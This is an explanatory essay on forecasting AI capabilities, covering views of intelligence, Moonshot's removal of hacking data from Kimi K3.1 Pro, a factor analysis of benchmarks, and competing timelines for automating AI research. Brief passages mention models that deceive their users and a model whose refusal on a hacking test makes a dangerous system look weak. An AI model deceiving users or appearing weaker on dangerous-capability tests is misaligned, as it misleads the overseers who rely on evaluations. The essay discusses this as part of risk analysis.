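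A forecaster can shorten the list of tasks by starting from an outcome. If the outcome is that AI takes over AI research, the relevant tasks are those that AI researchers do, and whether the system can repair pipes doesn't matter. The forecaster still chooses the list, but that choice can be right or wrong because the outcome determines which tasks belong on it.

### How each side reads risk

In *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025) trace many disagreements about AI to two views of intelligence. Realists see it as a single capacity that all intelligent systems have and researchers can measure. Pluralists see it as many capacities, each tied to a particular kind of agent and environment, with no common measure.

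The realist view has a formula, from Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter. They defined the intelligence of an agent π as

Υ(π) = Σ w_μ V_μ,

where V_μ is how well the agent does in environment μ and w_μ is the weight of that environment. Simpler environments get more weight. But how simple an environment is depends on the language used to describe it, so the choice of weights comes back as a choice of language.

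The two sides interpret the same observations differently:

| | Realists | Pluralists |
|---|---|---|
| Larger models do better on many tasks | Progress towards general intelligence | Better fit to the benchmarks people chose |
| A model fails at something easy | An engineering problem | A sign of a different kind of system |
| Main risk | Superintelligent systems that pursue their own goals | Many separate harms, such as biased decisions, lost jobs and misinformation |
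| Regulation | By general capability | By use, as in the EU's AI Act |

Oldenburg and colleagues support this with examples from well-known papers rather than a survey, and they say many researchers fall in between. The link between a view of intelligence and a view of risk is also weaker than the table suggests. For example, a pluralist who thinks hacking is a separate skill can still fear an AI system that is superhuman at hacking, and a realist who believes in one general capacity can expect it to grow slowly.

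Oldenburg and colleagues note that pluralism also has a problem: if every successful way of coping with an environment counts as intelligence, the word no longer distinguishes anything. They suggest that other properties then become more useful, including how dangerous a system is to other agents. This is an improvement for forecasting risk, because a forecaster who can measure danger directly doesn't need to settle what intelligence is.

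### A hacking score and four economic benchmarks

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot ran something close to an experiment on whether a dangerous skill can be separated from a model's other skills. Before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro, it removed material related to cyberattacks from the model's training data. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The model's predecessor had scored 33%. The Ukrainian news site InternetUA, in *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), adds that the company removed such material from the simulated tasks used to train the model by trial and error, and that the model kept its general programming skill.

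Removing hacking material from the training data lowered hacking ability but did not affect programming, so abilities do not all rise and fall together. Most of the gain in hacking remained, however, so hacking is not an entirely separate skill either. The unfiltered version gained 57.5 points over its predecessor, and the filter took away 9.5 of them, about a sixth. In log odds, which account for points being harder to gain near the top of the scale, it took away 27% of the gain.

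A general ability may not have produced the rest. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the new model has the same base as the old one and differs mainly in its later training, which included far more trial-and-error practice across hundreds of kinds of task. Better programming alone could account for much of the rise, since finding and exploiting a software flaw is largely programming. The filter may also have missed some material. The result is good evidence that hacking shares a cause with other skills Moonshot was training, but weaker evidence that the cause is a single general ability.

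Comparing the filtered and unfiltered versions is more useful to a forecaster. If their other scores are nearly the same, they would sit at almost the same point on a capability index. But one fails the hacking test 19% of the time and the other 9.5%.

In *One Capability or Many?* (August 2026), Zhu asked whether benchmarks of paid work measure anything that a general index misses. Zhu used a leaderboard with twelve benchmarks, four of them "economic", meaning that they imitate professional tasks or work that takes many steps with software tools. The main analysis covered 96 model configurations that had taken all twelve. A configuration is one model at one setting, such as how long it may reason, and the 96 configurations came from 89 distinct models.

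Zhu fixed two tests in advance. The structural test was whether the economic benchmarks form a factor of their own, and they did not. The first component accounted for 79.4% of the variance, and no second factor was larger than random data would produce. Release date alone accounted for half of the variation in scores on the first factor. Subtracting the effect of date lowered that factor's share of the common variance from 74.5% to 59.6%, though with so few models the drop could be due to chance.

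The predictive test hid one economic benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven. A simple average of the other scores accounted for 77% of the variance, while three factors accounted for 81%. The improvement is small but unlikely to be due to chance, at least with the linear methods that predicted best. With methods based on decision trees, which predicted worse, the average did better than the factors.

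The structural test therefore favours one dimension, while the predictive test favours several. Both results can be right, because a pattern has to be large to count as a factor in a sample of 96, but a much smaller pattern can still improve a prediction. The three factors also predicted the eight academic and technical benchmarks better than the average did, so the extra information is not specifically economic.

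An index that explains 77% of the variance is good enough for many purposes. But Zhu's test predicts one benchmark from others, including the other economic ones, so it doesn't show whether any of these scores predict how well a model does someone's job.

### What a forecast is about

A single capability axis works best for forecasting broad progress, such as whether next year's models will beat this year's on most benchmarks. These forecasts require benchmark scores to correlate and the causes of past progress to continue, but they don't require a single ability behind the scores or any comparison with people.

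To give a date for "human level", a forecaster also has to choose tasks and weights, and assume that the trend stays straight in the chosen units until AI reaches that level. People with the same expectations about every task can still name dates ten years apart, as in the example of programming and pipes. Many forecasters now avoid the phrase and predict a specific event instead, such as a company becoming willing to do without its human researchers.

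A single capability axis is least necessary for forecasting one dangerous ability. Hacking has risen along with other skills, so an index can suggest roughly when to start worrying about it. But a developer can raise or lower one skill, as Moonshot did, and tests of that skill will detect the change when an index doesn't.

Many dangers require several abilities at once, and averaging those abilities is the wrong way to forecast them. A plan that needs every ability becomes possible only when the last one arrives, while a plan that can use any of them becomes possible when the first one does. In the example above, where the average date is 2031, a plan that needed programming, office management and pipe repair would have to wait until 2040, but a plan that could use any one of them would be possible in 2026.

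A capability axis doesn't show what a system tends to do. Bostrom held that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. Two models with identical scores can differ in whether they deceive their users or follow instructions. Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026) treats these tendencies as a separate crux between two forecasters, who disagree about how well future AI systems will treat people and how much to infer from the fact that current ones mostly seem nice. A system's tendencies matter more as its capability increases.

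Behaviour can also distort the scores. A model that refuses to attack a test network gets a low hacking score, even if it is capable of the attack. Animal researchers would call the refusal a non-cognitive factor, and it can make a dangerous system look weak.

### 2027 or 2040

The METR report led several forecasters to bring their dates forward in November 2026. On 10 November, Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project forecast that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. Less than three months earlier, the one who expected it soonest had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. On 27 November, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published a conversation between Daniel Kokotajlo, a member of the group, and Ege Erdil, a Google DeepMind researcher whose median forecast for full automation is 2040.

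| Event | Forecaster | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI that can replace the best human AI researchers | AI Futures Project | Probably in 2027 |
| AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks | AI Futures Project | 35–65% before 2028 |
| An intelligence explosion that produces AI more competent than any human expert | Kokotajlo | More than 50% before 2029 |
| The same | Erdil | About 20% before 2029 |
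| Full automation | Erdil | Median of 2040 |

Comparing 2027 with 2040 exaggerates the disagreement because the dates are for different events. AI research is one kind of work, done on computers, while full automation includes all work. Someone who agreed with the AI Futures Project about when AI research will be automated could still give a much later date for everything else. One commenter on the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) expected automated programming slightly earlier than one of its authors did, but expected AI that beats all experts later. If both events had fixed positions on a single axis, an earlier date for one should mean an earlier date for the other.

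Breadth in this sense can't explain the difference between the third and fourth rows, because both men judged the same event. Kokotajlo puts the odds at better than even and Erdil at one to four. Erdil attributes the difference mainly to their disagreement about a software-only singularity, in which AI systems keep improving AI research with a fixed supply of computing power and real-world data. Each improvement would speed up the next, so that years of progress fit into months. Erdil gives this a 10 to 20% chance in the next three years, and Kokotajlo gives it more than 50%.

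Even if AI takes over AI research, breadth may still matter. For the result to be better than every expert in every field, faster research would have to produce abilities in fields far from AI research. Kokotajlo expects present weaknesses, such as the need for huge amounts of data, to disappear quickly as progress accelerates. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), Patel similarly extrapolates from AI's success in fields where computers can check the answers, first to AI research and then to every field by 2030. The step from AI research to every field is reasonable if better research yields a better way of learning that works everywhere, but less so if each field needs its own data and practice. The factor of 20 between easily checked software tasks and METR's tasks suggests that progress can be very uneven even within programming.

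Unevenness seems to have mattered more in Erdil's earlier forecasts. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2025, Erdil expected human-level AI to take another three decades, and one part of the discussion was titled "Even reasoning models lack animal intelligence". A *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, which its poster had not checked against the recording, attributes Erdil's long timelines to the view that acting independently in the world is a much harder problem than specialised intelligence. Erdil has since become less sceptical about such abilities, and expects that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at about human speed.

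Breadth explains part of the 13 years between the headline dates, but probably little of the disagreement about 2029. A capability index won't resolve that disagreement quickly, because it would rise in both forecasts. Watching whether research keeps accelerating when computing power does not grow would provide better evidence.
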